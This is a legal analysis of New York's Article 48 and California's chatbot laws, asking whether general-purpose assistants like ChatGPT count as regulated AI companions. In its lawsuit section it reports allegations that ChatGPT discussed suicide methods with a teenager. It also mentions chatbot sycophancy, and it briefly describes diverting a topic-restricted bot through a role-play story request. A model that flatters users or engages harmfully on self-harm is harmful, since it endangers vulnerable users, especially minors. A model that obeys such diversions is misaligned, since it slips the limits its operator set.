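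For ChatGPT, the main effect of Article 48 is to remove the defence that its maker primarily designed and marketed it for efficiency. Under Article 47, a maker who proved this could avoid the definition even if its assistant showed all three behaviours and a court found that the maker had designed it to simulate a relationship through them. Under Article 48, the same assistant is an AI companion regardless of its primary purpose, and every AI companion is a covered AI companion.

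Restoring paragraph (c) alone would not have taken ChatGPT out of the 2026 law, because ChatGPT would probably still meet the first sentence of section 1800(5). Leaving the paragraph out matters more for apps that pick from prewritten replies, which the 2026 law can reach only through the 2025 definition. Such an app could remember its users, ask each morning how they feel and talk them through their worries, even though its maker sells it mainly as a productivity tool. Paragraph (c) might keep that app out of Article 47, but Article 48 would cover it as an AI companion unless one of the newer exemptions applied.

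A smaller difference is who counts as a user. Article 47 covers only people who use an AI companion "for personal use", but Article 48's definition of a covered user omits that phrase. The 2026 law can therefore cover a seventeen-year-old who uses an assistant at her summer job, although the exemption for internal business systems might apply.

In July, while the 2026 bill was awaiting signature, Eichen and Leong also noted that it was much broader than the existing law. They wrote that the new bill "applies to any generative chatbot that converses with users".

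### The duties that remain in force

The New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) sets out the other duty, to tell users clearly that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues.

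Alex Bores, who later sponsored Article 48 in the Assembly, explained the purpose of the reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people start to treat an AI as human even when they know they are talking to one, and that the notice interrupts that process.

Both duties protect users of every age, and breaching them can cost an operator up to $15,000 a day. Article 48 leaves these duties in place, since section 1804(3) provides that it does not "supersede, amend, or repeal" Article 47. From January, the operator of a companion app will have to comply with both articles. The provider of a general-purpose assistant may still argue that Article 47 does not require it to give any user a three-hour reminder.

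## How "advanced chatbot" became "covered AI companion"

For its first four months, the bill that became Article 48 regulated "advanced chatbots". On 1 June 2026, three days before the Senate voted, legislators changed the term to "covered AI companion" but kept the wording of the definition. A court deciding whether the law covers ChatGPT may want to know why they changed the term.

### The three Senate prints

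When New York legislators amend a bill, the new version gets a letter after its number. S9051 has three Senate versions: the original of 27 January, print A and print B. Gonzalez introduced the first version alone, and by print B she had thirteen co-sponsors from both parties.

Gonzalez's own committee approved the bill on 25 February, at its first meeting of the session, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). On 10 March, supporters held a press conference asking for the bill to be included in the state budget, which is how Article 47 had passed a year earlier. The New York State Senate's *NY Lawmakers and Common Sense Media Demand Passage of Online Protections* (2026) lists Gonzalez and Bores among the speakers. The bill ultimately passed separately from the budget in June. The date of print B comes from FastDemocracy's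 bill-tracking page, *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026).

| Provision | January bill | Print A | Print B (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the regulated system | Advanced chatbot | Advanced chatbot | Covered AI companion |
| Definition | Generative AI with a natural language interface and ongoing, adaptive responses | Same | Same, with AI companions expressly included |
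| "I", "my" and "me" for the chatbot | Restricted | No restriction | No restriction |
| Flattery | Restricted if put above the user's safety | Restricted | Restricted |
| Promoting serious physical harm to others | Restricted | Restricted | Not on the list |
| Who can sue | Injured people and the attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Developers among the "responsible parties" | Yes | Yes | No |
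| Start date | 180th day after becoming law | Same | 1 January 2027 |

The New York State Senate's copy of the Assembly bill shows that the Assembly's print B has the same text as the Senate's print A, including the name "advanced chatbot". Someone who looks up print B in the Assembly instead of the Senate will therefore find the old name and the old start date.

### What else the drafters changed

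The ban on "I", "my" and "me" in the New York State Senate's January print would probably have changed general-purpose assistants more than any other provision. The Business Council of New York State objected in May that a shopping assistant could not tell a child "I found three options for you". Print A does not include the ban, so an assistant may now refer to itself in the first person if it doesn't suggest that it is human or has feelings.

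The drafters also made a less visible change to the structure of the list. In January, they listed nine behaviours, including flattery, personal opinions and the use of old health information, as examples of features that "simulate companionship or an interpersonal relationship with a user". An operator could have argued that a compliment about an essay was not a restricted feature unless it helped to simulate companionship. In print A, the drafters removed that heading and made most of the behaviours restricted features in their own right. Companionship now appears only in the category that lets the attorney general add features by regulation.

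The drafters also widened the rule on flattery. The January wording applied to outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". An assistant that praised a boy's plan to stop eating would have broken that rule, but one that called his mediocre poem brilliant probably would not. Since print A, the rule has applied to any flattery, whether or not anyone's safety is at stake. This matters a good deal for general-purpose assistants, which are much more likely to overpraise a user's homework than to endorse a dangerous plan.

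Other changes favoured the companies. The January bill let injured people sue any "responsible party". If a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself and he then did, the court would presume that the chatbot had contributed unless the company showed otherwise. Print A removed both the right to sue and this presumption. The signed law still defines "responsible party", though no other provision uses the term.

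In print B, legislators stopped naming developers as responsible parties and removed the words "directly or indirectly" from the definition of an operator. These changes make it harder for the bill to reach a company that only licenses its model to someone else's app. They help OpenAI little with ChatGPT, because it offers ChatGPT to users itself.

In print B, legislators also removed "substantial physical harm to others" from the list but kept suicide and self-harm. They replaced the floating start date with a fixed one, which turned out to be earlier. Under the old wording, Hochul's signature on 28 October would have put the law into effect on 26 April 2027.

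### A new label or a narrower law?

A company defending a general-purpose assistant could argue from the new name that the Legislature had heard the complaints about homework tools and decided to confine the law to products that behave like friends. Courts usually assume that an amendment has a purpose, and legislators seldom replace a bill's central term by accident. Here they replaced "chatbot," a neutral word, with "companion," which New York law already used for a narrower class of products. They also changed the titles of the article and the bill to match.

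The rest of print B makes it hard to read the new name as limiting the term to companions. In the New York State Senate's final text, legislators kept the old defining sentence and stated that the term was not limited to AI companions. They also added an exemption for single-purpose research and efficiency tools, which would have been largely unnecessary if the new name covered only companions.

In a memo on 9 May, the Business Council of New York State objected to three parts of the Assembly's first amended version: the ban on the word "I", private lawsuits, and liability for developers who have no contact with users. Legislators had removed all three by 1 June. The council had also argued, at greater length, that the definition of "advanced chatbot" was far too broad and should "match the actual risk", but legislators left the defining sentence unchanged.

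That sequence doesn't prove that anyone amended the bill because of the memo. But Bloomberg Government reported that Bores acknowledged significant opposition to the bill from technology and business groups. He and Gonzalez probably knew those groups' most common objection.

Gonzalez was using the word "companion" before it entered the bill's defined term. When she announced the bill in January, she said that "companion chatbots are endangering our youth", although the New York State Senate's text at the time regulated advanced chatbots and did not require companionship. She used the word for the danger she had in mind, but the definition she sponsored went well beyond that danger. The June change brought the bill's vocabulary closer to hers. The word is a poor guide to the bill's scope, since she had already used it when the defined term gave no support for the narrower reading.

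The bill prints don't explain why legislators changed the name, so their reasons can only be guessed at. One plausible reason is that they were answering the complaint that the bill ignored Article 47. Borrowing the word "companion" and citing the older definition connects the two laws without narrowing the new one. Another is that a ban on unsafe AI companions for children is easier to defend politically than a set of restrictions on chatbots in general.

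The evidence suggests that the change was mostly one of label. The definition is slightly wider than it was in January, though, because the added reference to AI companions can bring in some scripted apps that don't generate content.

### The votes of June 2026

The Senate passed print B on 4 June by 60 votes to none, with one senator absent and two excused (New York State Senate, 2026). No senator spoke on it. *The Stenographic Record* (New York State Senate, 2026) shows the clerk reading out the bill's number, sponsor and start date, calling the roll and announcing the result. The Senate passed dozens of bills the same way that day, the last scheduled day of the session.

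The unanimous vote shows only that nobody in the Senate wanted to vote against the bill, not that senators strongly supported everything in its text. Because there was no debate, there is no record of a senator asking whether the definition covers ChatGPT and the sponsor answering. Lawyers look for that kind of exchange when a term is in dispute.

Some opponents may still have been responding to the old wording. On the day of the Senate vote, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, sent a lawyer for the Senate minority a letter asking for the bill to be laid aside. CCIA (2026) criticized the definition of "advanced chatbots" and the rule about putting flattery above safety, neither of which was still in the bill under that name or in that form. But its main objection to the definition still applied, because the bill kept the words that CCIA said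 would capture AI tutors, language apps and research tools.

CCIA also argued that the restrictions could push teenagers toward companion services run from abroad or sold on a grey market. That is a serious practical objection to a wide law, but it gives no reason to think that the Legislature had passed a narrow one.

The Assembly passed the bill unanimously on 5 June. Bores told his colleagues that they could no longer look parents in the eyes and tell them that legislators were not taking their children's safety seriously. Few people outside the chamber adopted the new label. City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, called the bill a "far-reaching piece of legislation" on AI chatbot features used by children.

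### What the bill's authors had in mind

The attorney general's office helped write the bill, and it will enforce the law and write any regulations under it. Letitia James was already looking at general-purpose assistants in December 2025, seven weeks before Gonzalez introduced the bill, when she and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that had harmful conversations with children and vulnerable people. MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025) lists Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the recipients. The letter was not about New York's definition, but it would be surprising if the office had written to ChatGPT's maker and then helped draft a chatbot law that excluded ChatGPT.

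Common Sense Media, the other partner, was more explicit. Its May fact sheet gave the wide use of general-purpose chatbots as a reason to pass the bill. The fact sheet is not reliable on every detail, since it puts the civil penalty at $5,000 per violation and all three Senate prints put it at $25,000. But it is a good source for the group's own reasons for wanting a wide definition.

The organisation kept the same account after the bill was renamed, and did not treat the new name as a concession. In a statement on the final vote on 5 June, Common Sense Media (2026) praised legislators for acting against chatbots that may start out as "a homework helper" and soon offer a sexual relationship or become "a suicide coach". Fifteen-year-olds usually use a general-purpose assistant as a homework helper. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which also campaigned for the bill, did not treat the new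 name as a concession either. It said that technology companies had "killed or gutted" similar bills in other states and that New York had just passed the strongest protections in the country.

These statements are limited evidence, because advocates do not vote on bills and most of New York's 213 legislators may never have read the fact sheet. Common Sense's founder, James Steyer, had also said in January that the bill would keep "unsafe AI companion chatbots" away from children, wording that fits the narrower reading. But the statements do establish that the people closest to the drafting knew the definition covered assistants and wanted it to.

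### How teenagers use assistants

The fact sheet's statistical argument begins with *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a 2025 Common Sense survey which reported that 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. What that figure means depends on how the teenagers understood the question. The survey described AI companions as digital friends or characters for conversations that feel personal, and contrasted them with assistants that mainly answer questions. But it also included products such as ChatGPT and Claude when people use them as companions, so a teenager who had once asked ChatGPT for advice about a friend could reasonably have answered yes.

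In the Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, based on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% said they used AI chatbots. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 59%, followed by Gemini at 23%. Character.AI, the best-known companion app on the list, was used by 9%.

It would be odd for more teenagers to use companions than to use chatbots of any kind. Wording may explain some of the gap between 72% and 64%, since teenagers who have tried something once may not say they use it. The most likely explanation for the rest is that many teenagers in the Common Sense survey were thinking of general-purpose assistants. That makes the 72% a bad estimate of how many have used a companion app. It also supports the fact sheet's claim that general-purpose chatbots have more young users, though Pew's figures for individual products are much more direct evidence.

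Using an assistant is different from treating it as a friend, though. Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) reported that 54% of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Even in the Common Sense survey, only a third of teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction or relationships, and common reasons for using them included entertainment and curiosity.

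Studies of actual conversations give even smaller shares. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic, and put 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% under games and role-play. Anthropic's *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional in this broad sense, and found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

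An opponent of the law could fairly cite these numbers to show that companionship is a marginal use of assistants, but even a small share amounts to many messages. ChatGPT's users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and 1.9% of that is roughly 340 million. A more serious problem with relying on these numbers is that neither study is about children. The ChatGPT study left out users who gave their age as under eighteen, and Anthropic requires Claude's users to be adults. Teenagers might use assistants for company less than adults do, or much more, and these figures don't show which.

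The fact sheet cites no source alongside its claim that children who start with schoolwork can come to trust a chatbot as a friend. Anthropic observed that in some long conversations, adults who had come for advice or coaching began seeking companionship. This shows that the shift can happen, but not how often it happens with children or whether they then trust the chatbot too much.

### Lawsuits and the question of cause

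The claim that assistants "can produce the same types of harm" as companion apps is harder to test. The fact sheet cites the stories of four young people, identified by first name as Sewell, Adam, Juliana and Sam. Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine had used ChatGPT. The fact sheet also lists seven lawsuits against OpenAI. Only one, brought by the family of seventeen-year-old Amaurie Lacey, concerned a minor, so the other six are better evidence of risks to adults than of risks to the children the bill protects.

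The Raine case had the most influence on the debate, and it fits the fact sheet's account of how an assistant becomes a confidant. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024, according to the complaint his parents filed in a California court in August 2025. He later confided in ChatGPT about his mental health, and his parents allege that it discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. He died in April 2025.

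OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its response to the suit, the company said that Adam had bypassed its safety measures in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. This is partly compatible with the suit's account, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one reply and do harm in another. The conversation logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much harder to show what Adam would have done without it.

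Supporters of the bill did not always distinguish allegations from court findings. Bloomberg Government reported the link between ChatGPT and Adam's death as his family's allegation, but in its June statement Common Sense thanked his mother for speaking out after a chatbot had "coached" him to suicide, as though a court had already found this.

The eight states filed their suits against OpenAI in October 2026, four months after the Legislature had voted, so the suits cannot have shaped the definition. They rest on consumer protection law, under which a state can generally win by proving that a company misled people or treated them unfairly. Arizona, for example, could prove that ChatGPT pushed teenagers to share personal information without proving that it caused anyone's death.

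There is strong evidence that teenagers use general-purpose assistants far more than companion apps, and moderate evidence that a minority turn to the assistants for emotional support. Whether the assistants have caused deaths is still contested. A court interpreting section 1800(5) would not have to settle that dispute, because it would be asking which products the legislature meant to regulate, and legislatures often regulate products before anyone has proved their effects.

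## Which chatbots are exempt, and why an open-ended assistant is not

Section 1801(2) exempts some covered AI companions from the twelve restrictions. The exemptions depend on why the operator offers the chatbot and, in most cases, on what the chatbot can talk about. A general-purpose assistant that anyone can sign up for meets neither requirement.

### The three exempt purposes

In the New York State Senate's final text, the restrictions don't apply where an operator makes a covered AI companion available "solely" for one of these purposes:

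- customer service, which includes information about a business's products or a customer's account;
- "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance";
- a business entity's "internal purposes or employee productivity".

To be exempt, chatbots for customer service, efficiency, research or technical help must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Internal business systems don't have to meet this condition.

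An exempt chatbot is free of all twelve restrictions, including those on sexual content and the promotion of suicide. This is less worrying for a chatbot that has to stay on topic to qualify. If a parcel-tracking bot discussed self-harm with a child, that would show it could respond outside its purpose, and its operator would have trouble claiming the exemption. The exemption for office assistants has no such safeguard, perhaps because the drafters expected the users to be adults.

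The word "solely" applies to the purpose for which the operator makes the chatbot available, not to how a particular person uses it. ChatGPT therefore doesn't become exempt when a girl asks it only about chemistry.

### Why a general-purpose assistant fails

The customer-service exemption does not apply to ChatGPT because OpenAI does not offer it just to answer questions about OpenAI's products. The exemption for a business's internal operations does not cover a teenager using it at home. Nor is ChatGPT available "solely" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Much of what people do with it fits those purposes, such as shortening an email or fixing a spreadsheet formula, but OpenAI also offers it for bedtime stories, dinner ideas and idle conversation.

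Even if the operator rewrote its terms and advertisements to present the assistant purely as a research tool, the assistant would answer a question about a quarrel with a friend, so it would fail the exemption's condition about other topics.

Marketing an open-ended assistant for a single purpose does not make it exempt. Section 1801(2) does not mention marketing, unlike the corresponding exclusion in the 2025 law. Advertisements could still serve as evidence of purpose, but they are more likely to hurt the operator than to help. An advertisement that invites people to talk about anything undermines the claim that the product has a single purpose, and an assistant advertised for spreadsheets can still discuss heartbreak.

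The operator's best argument is probably that if the specified purpose is research on any subject, no topic falls outside it. The text gives this argument some support, because the Legislature did not say who specifies the purpose or how narrowly. But a court would probably reject it, because the condition would then have no effect on the chatbots with the widest range. The argument also fits ChatGPT badly, because ChatGPT does things other than research, such as writing limericks. A tool that only finds and summarises academic papers has a much better claim to the exemption, even though those papers cover nearly every subject.

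### How the exemptions changed

The exemptions changed more than the definition did as the bill moved through the Senate.

| Exempt purpose | January bill | Print A | Print B (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | No topic condition | Must be unable to respond on other topics and may only respond directly to prompts | Must be unable to respond on other topics |
| Efficiency, research or technical assistance | No exemption | No exemption | Must be unable to respond on other topics |
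| Internal use | Partnerships, corporations, and state and local agencies | Same | Business entities |

Under the New York State Senate's January text, a shop's chatbot could be exempt even if it could discuss anything, as long as the shop offered it solely for customer service. The inability condition first appeared in print A, which legislators produced after 28 April, when FastDemocracy's *S 9051* (2026) records the bill leaving the Finance Committee.

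Print A of the New York State Senate bill exempted a customer-service bot only if its outputs were also "limited to direct responses to user prompts". A bot that opened the conversation by offering to help find a size might have lost its exemption. Legislators dropped that limit in print B.

Print B also created the exempt category for efficiency, research and technical assistance, which included the inability condition from the start. This gave makers of narrow tools a new exemption. Without that condition, the maker of a general-purpose assistant could at least have argued that its product's purpose made it exempt. No version of the bill exempted an open-ended assistant offered to the public.

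The exemption for internal use also changed, in what may well be a drafting accident. Earlier versions exempted systems that a "state or local government agency" used internally, but the signed law refers only to a "business entity", a term it does not define. A bank can rely on the exemption when it gives its staff an assistant, but a town government probably can't, because few people would call a town a business. The town's supplier may then have to remove the restricted features or check the employees' ages.

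### A shop's bot, a coding assistant and an office licence

The easiest case for an exemption is a camping shop's website chatbot that answers questions about the shop's tents, prices and returns. Even so, the wording is tight, because the bot must "strictly" provide information about products or services, or information strictly related to customer service. If a customer asks which tent would suit the Adirondacks in November, the bot has to mention cold and wind to recommend one, and this seems to be within its purpose. If it goes on to plan the whole trip, including where to eat, it has probably gone beyond that purpose.

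A coding assistant fits "technical assistance" well, but many run on general-purpose models and will also suggest a birthday present or discuss a break-up. Such an assistant fails the inability condition, even if every customer bought it for programming. The operator can try to restrict it to code, but programs can be about anything. A boy could ask for a script that prints a comforting letter to someone whose girlfriend has left him, and the assistant might write the letter too.

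Unlike the coding company, an accounting firm that licenses a general-purpose assistant for its employees can probably rely on the exemption for internal use, no matter how many topics the assistant can discuss. A seventeen-year-old on a summer placement there could use an exempt assistant at work and a covered one on the train home, even if both run on the same model.

This result assumes that each deployment counts separately. If "the covered AI companion" meant the whole product, a model that its maker also sold to the public would never be available "solely" for internal use, and few offices would qualify for the exemption. The phrase "made available to covered users" also fits better if each deployment is considered separately. The firm could still lose the exemption by encouraging employees to use their accounts for private conversations in the evening.

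### What "unable" demands of a language model

A model trained on general text can discuss far more than a camping shop wants it to. The shop's cheapest remedy is to give the model a hidden instruction to answer only questions about camping equipment. It could also add a separate program that checks each question and draft reply and blocks any that are off topic. Or it could restrict the software to answers that an employee has already approved. This last method is the most secure, but a system that uses it may fall outside the definition and so not need the exemption.

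Users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions. A customer might ask for a story in which two campers in a tent explain the French Revolution to each other. A filter will catch only some of these requests.

If "unable" means that no possible wording could produce an off-topic answer, hardly any chatbot built on a language model would qualify for the exemption, and courts try not to read a provision in a way that leaves it with almost no effect. Requiring only that the operator tell the model to stay on topic would be too loose, because a chatbot that a child can divert within a minute isn't unable to respond on other topics in any ordinary sense.

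A court might take a middle position and ask whether the operator's controls hold up in normal use, including use by children who test them. I find this the most sensible reading, but the statute's wording makes it harder to defend. Section 1804 requires age checks to "reasonably guard against circumvention", but the exemptions contain no such qualification, and the attorney general could argue that legislators left it out on purpose. Her office could also settle the question by regulation, for example by describing the tests a restricted chatbot must pass.

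If the camping bot explains the French Revolution to a fourteen-year-old, the shop may lose its exemption, but it breaks the law only if it also provides one of the twelve restricted features. A cautious shop may want to keep its bot on topic and remove those features as well, because the statute gives operators no time to correct a mistake before facing penalties. The Business Council of New York State's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), the 9 May memo against the bill, criticized the lack of a correction period, but legislators did not add one.

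The condition creates a worse problem when a child in distress writes to a narrow chatbot. If a boy tells the camping bot that he wants to die and the bot gives him the number of a crisis line, it has arguably responded on a topic outside its purpose. An operator who read the condition literally would have a reason to build a bot that ignored him. A court could avoid this by treating the reply as a refusal to discuss the topic combined with a referral. Legislators very likely wanted that result, but they did not address it in the text.

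### Homework tutors and reading assistants

The exemptions fit education worst, because none of them mentions it. A homework tutor might qualify as research assistance when it helps a pupil find sources for an essay. But explaining why the product of two negative numbers is positive is teaching, which is not naturally described as "research" or "technical assistance". The operator could argue that technical assistance means any specialised help, but that would be a strained reading of the term.

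Even if a court accepted that argument, the tutor would have to keep to its subject. A tutor that teaches only algebra might manage this, but one that covers the whole school curriculum has little left outside its purpose, since a lesson on *Romeo and Juliet* can easily turn to love, family quarrels and suicide. Popular AI likewise concludes that an open-ended tutor does not qualify for the exemption just because a student uses it for homework.

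A reading assistant used by a school may have no exemption even if it can only help children read. It is as narrow as the statute requires, but its purpose isn't on the list. The exemption for internal use is unlikely to help a public school, which is not obviously a business entity. Under print A, a school district could have argued that it was a local agency using the system internally. A private school could still try to claim this exemption, but teaching pupils looks more like the service it provides than an internal purpose.

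It is also unclear whether a public school that built its own assistant would be an operator, because the definition of "operator" lists people, firms and other businesses. More commonly, a company supplies the assistant to the pupils, and that company is probably an operator.

Without an exemption, the reading assistant can still listen to a child read, correct her and explain hard words. But if she told it last week that she is dyslexic, it is not allowed to use that to adapt today's text. The restriction covers only information "acquired from the user", so a teacher could probably enter the same fact in the settings, though this is a clumsy workaround for a tool meant to adapt to the child.

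### The industry's objection and the supporters' reason

One of the Business Council of New York State's main complaints was the lack of an exemption for education. Its examples were a school district with an AI reading assistant, a non-profit that teaches languages to underserved communities, and a university that offers a research tool to high-school students. It also argued that if companies withdrew such tools, poorer pupils, who may use them instead of private tutors, would suffer most.

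The memo addressed an earlier version of the bill, and the final text resolves some of its objections. The university's research tool may now be exempt, provided that it can't respond on other topics, and so may coding assistants, which the council had also listed. The council also listed customer-service bots and workplace productivity software, but the January bill already exempted those when operators offered them solely for such purposes. The final text doesn't exempt the reading assistant or the language lessons, and it has no category for accessibility tools. The council's objection about education is still correct.

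The memo's prediction about poorer pupils is less certain, because it gives no evidence that companies would withdraw their tools, and the law lets them keep serving children without the restricted features. But some of those features are ordinary in teaching. The council gives the example of a tutor telling a pupil "I think you did a great job on that answer", which might count as a personal opinion or as flattery. A company might reasonably decide that a small educational product isn't worth the risk.

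CCIA (2026) first raised its objection about AI tutors on 25 February, before the inability condition existed. CCIA (2026) added, in a 1 July letter asking Hochul to veto the bill, that the restrictions would "effectively eliminate" tutoring that adapts to the pupil and special-education tools that use emotional engagement to motivate learners. The claim about special-education tools is stronger, because a tool that motivates children by expressing feelings would directly conflict with the restrictions, while a tutor can still adapt its next question to a pupil's last answer.

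In its letter, CCIA warned that the bill might cover customer-service chatbots and productivity tools, but didn't mention that print B exempts narrow versions of both. It proposed protecting only children under thirteen, the age limit in federal children's privacy law. That would have exempted tutoring chatbots for most high-school students, but it would also not have protected Adam Raine, who was sixteen.

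According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC predicted only that companies might have to restrict tutors and coding assistants, which is fairer than saying they would have to eliminate them. For coding assistants, the complaint now applies mainly to those that can also discuss other topics.

Supporters' concern, as described in Common Sense Media's fact sheet, was that a child would drift from schoolwork to personal topics and come to trust the chatbot's replies too much. A chatbot that can't discuss personal topics doesn't present that danger. This probably explains the inability condition, although the fact sheet doesn't cover the exemptions.

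This reasoning justifies refusing an exemption to an open-ended tutor, since a homework exemption without a topic condition could have let ChatGPT's maker offer children a "study mode" with every restricted feature intact. It does not justify treating a reading assistant that can only help with reading more strictly than a camping shop's bot. Legislators could have added education to the list of purposes and kept the inability condition, which would have addressed the council's best example without exempting any general-purpose assistant.

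## How California and other states draw the line

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, about a year before Hochul signed Article 48. Its definition shares several phrases with New York's, such as "natural language interface" and "user inputs". The main difference is that only California's definition requires a system to be able to keep someone company.

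### The elements of SB 243

Under section 22601 of the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a companion chatbot is an artificial intelligence system that:

1. has a natural language interface;
2. gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs"; and
3. must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs".

The word "including" follows the third element and introduces two traits, "anthropomorphic features" and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Anthropomorphic features are those that make a machine seem like a person, such as a name, a voice or talk of its own feelings. The Legislature defined neither anthropomorphic features nor social needs, which presumably include company, affection and having someone to confide in.

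The word "including" is ambiguous. It may introduce two examples of how a chatbot can meet social needs, in which case a chatbot that comforts people well but then forgets them could still qualify. Or it may introduce two further requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), an early analysis of the law, lists the human features and the lasting relationship alongside the other elements, which suggests that they are requirements.

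The meaning of "interaction" also matters. SB 243 originally required a reminder every three hours during "continuing companion chatbot interactions" with a known minor. Since an interaction can apparently last for hours, the word seems to mean a whole session rather than a single message. A relationship "across multiple interactions" is therefore probably one that carries over from one session to the next.

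California excludes three kinds of product from the definition. The comparison below sets them, and the main elements, beside New York's.

| Point | California (SB 243) | New York (Article 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any AI that infers outputs from its input | Generative AI |
| Responses | Adaptive and human-like | Ongoing and adaptive |
| Social needs | Must be capable of meeting them | Not required |
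| Human features and a lasting relationship | Listed as ways of meeting social needs | Not required |
| Customer-service bots | Excluded if that is their only use | Exempt if that is their sole purpose and they can't respond on other topics |
| Research and technical help | Technical assistance, internal research and some productivity tools excluded if that is their only use | Exempt on the same two conditions as customer service |
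| Video-game characters | Excluded if they keep to the game and can't discuss certain sensitive topics | No exemption |
| Stand-alone smart speakers | Excluded if they sustain no relationship and are unlikely to stir emotions | No exemption |

The most important difference is that New York's definition omits social needs. California's law applies only to chatbots that meet a social need, which would be hard to show for one that only solves equations.

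California also leaves out two of New York's words, "generative" and "ongoing". An app that uses machine learning to pick from prewritten replies is AI under California's definition, even though it composes nothing new. If the app can give lonely people real company, it may well be a companion chatbot there. New York covers such an app only if it meets the narrower 2025 definition.

### Whether ChatGPT meets California's test

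ChatGPT plainly has a natural language interface and gives adaptive, human-like responses. Any dispute would be about social needs.

Because of the word "capable", the test depends on what a product can do, whatever its maker built it for. Evidence that people mostly use ChatGPT for essays, recipes and code would not help OpenAI much, because a product can be capable of things people rarely use it for. In a Pew survey, 12% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is some evidence of capability, although Pew did not ask whether the chatbots had met their needs.

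A court would be unlikely to agree if OpenAI argued that software cannot meet a social need and can only imitate someone who does, because the same argument would exempt every companion app from the law.

The other two traits are easier to find. ChatGPT writes in the first person, can express sympathy, and has a memory feature that lets it pick up a subject from an earlier conversation. It is arguable whether this amounts to sustaining a relationship, but the text requires only that the system be "able" to sustain one, which doesn't depend on how any one user treats ChatGPT.

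The capability test would cover too much if applied to the model alone. Nearly any large language model could play a devoted friend if its operator allowed it, so parcel-tracking bots built on one would count. The definition applies to a system with an interface, so it makes more sense to ask what the finished product will do for a user who wants company.

This gives operators an option in California that they lack in New York. An operator could remove memory, the warm tone and role-play until nobody could reasonably find companionship in the product, and argue that SB 243 no longer applies to it. In New York, the same changes would help the operator comply with Article 48, but the product would remain a covered AI companion. For ChatGPT, the Californian option is mostly theoretical, because OpenAI would have to remove much of what its users like.

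### Adam's Law keeps the definition

California legislated on companion chatbots again with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Section 21810.5 of the enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 1119* (2026), gives "companion chatbot" the meaning it already has in section 22601.

Section 21810 names the new chapter "Adam's Law", after Adam Raine. In the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the bill's three authors announced its passage and described Raine as having died "after coaching by ChatGPT". They presented that account as fact, although OpenAI disputes it, and it shows which product they had in mind. If the definition excluded ChatGPT, this child-safety law would have done nothing to protect the boy it is named after.

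A short title is not an operative provision, and courts give it little weight. Still, New York's label "companion" suggests a narrower law than the definition describes, while the name Adam's Law suggests that "companion chatbot" reaches beyond companion apps.

The text of SB 1119 provides better evidence. It excludes from its definition of operator any entity that makes a companion chatbot available only to its personnel "for use in workplace settings", and any college that provides one only for educational settings. Employers are much more likely to give staff a general-purpose assistant than a virtual romantic partner, so the exclusions make most sense if legislators thought such assistants could be companion chatbots. This isn't conclusive, because legislators may also have been trying to reassure nervous employers and colleges.

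SB 1119's audit rules also suggest that its definition covers more than companion apps. They require independent child-safety audits but exempt operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year until 2032. Makers of companion apps are mostly small companies, so if the definition covered only their products, the audit requirement would apply to almost nobody for its first three years.

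Adam's Law also helps clarify whether a chatbot with its memory off is covered. Operators must disable "persistent conversational memory" by default for child users, and only a parent can change the setting. As with New York's limits on memory, it would make little sense if complying with this rule exempted an operator from the law. A chatbot with memory disabled for a particular child must therefore still be covered, at least if the product can remember other users.

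### What legislators, companies and lawyers say about coverage

*Companion chatbots* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 1 July 2026, makes the most direct statement: general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". Its reasons match the definition fairly well: many of these systems use the first person and emotional language, recall earlier chats, and can be highly sycophantic. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has likened ChatGPT to the sentient AI in the film *Her*.

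The staff also listed eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence involving teenagers or young adults. Six concerned ChatGPT and two concerned Character.AI. The list does not measure how dangerous each product is, because ChatGPT has far more users. But legislators who read it would have understood that the alleged harms were not confined to companion apps.

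California courts often consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear. This analysis is poor evidence of what legislators meant in 2025, since it came nine months after SB 243. It is more useful for interpreting SB 1119, because legislators had the staff's broad reading that summer and kept the definition unchanged.

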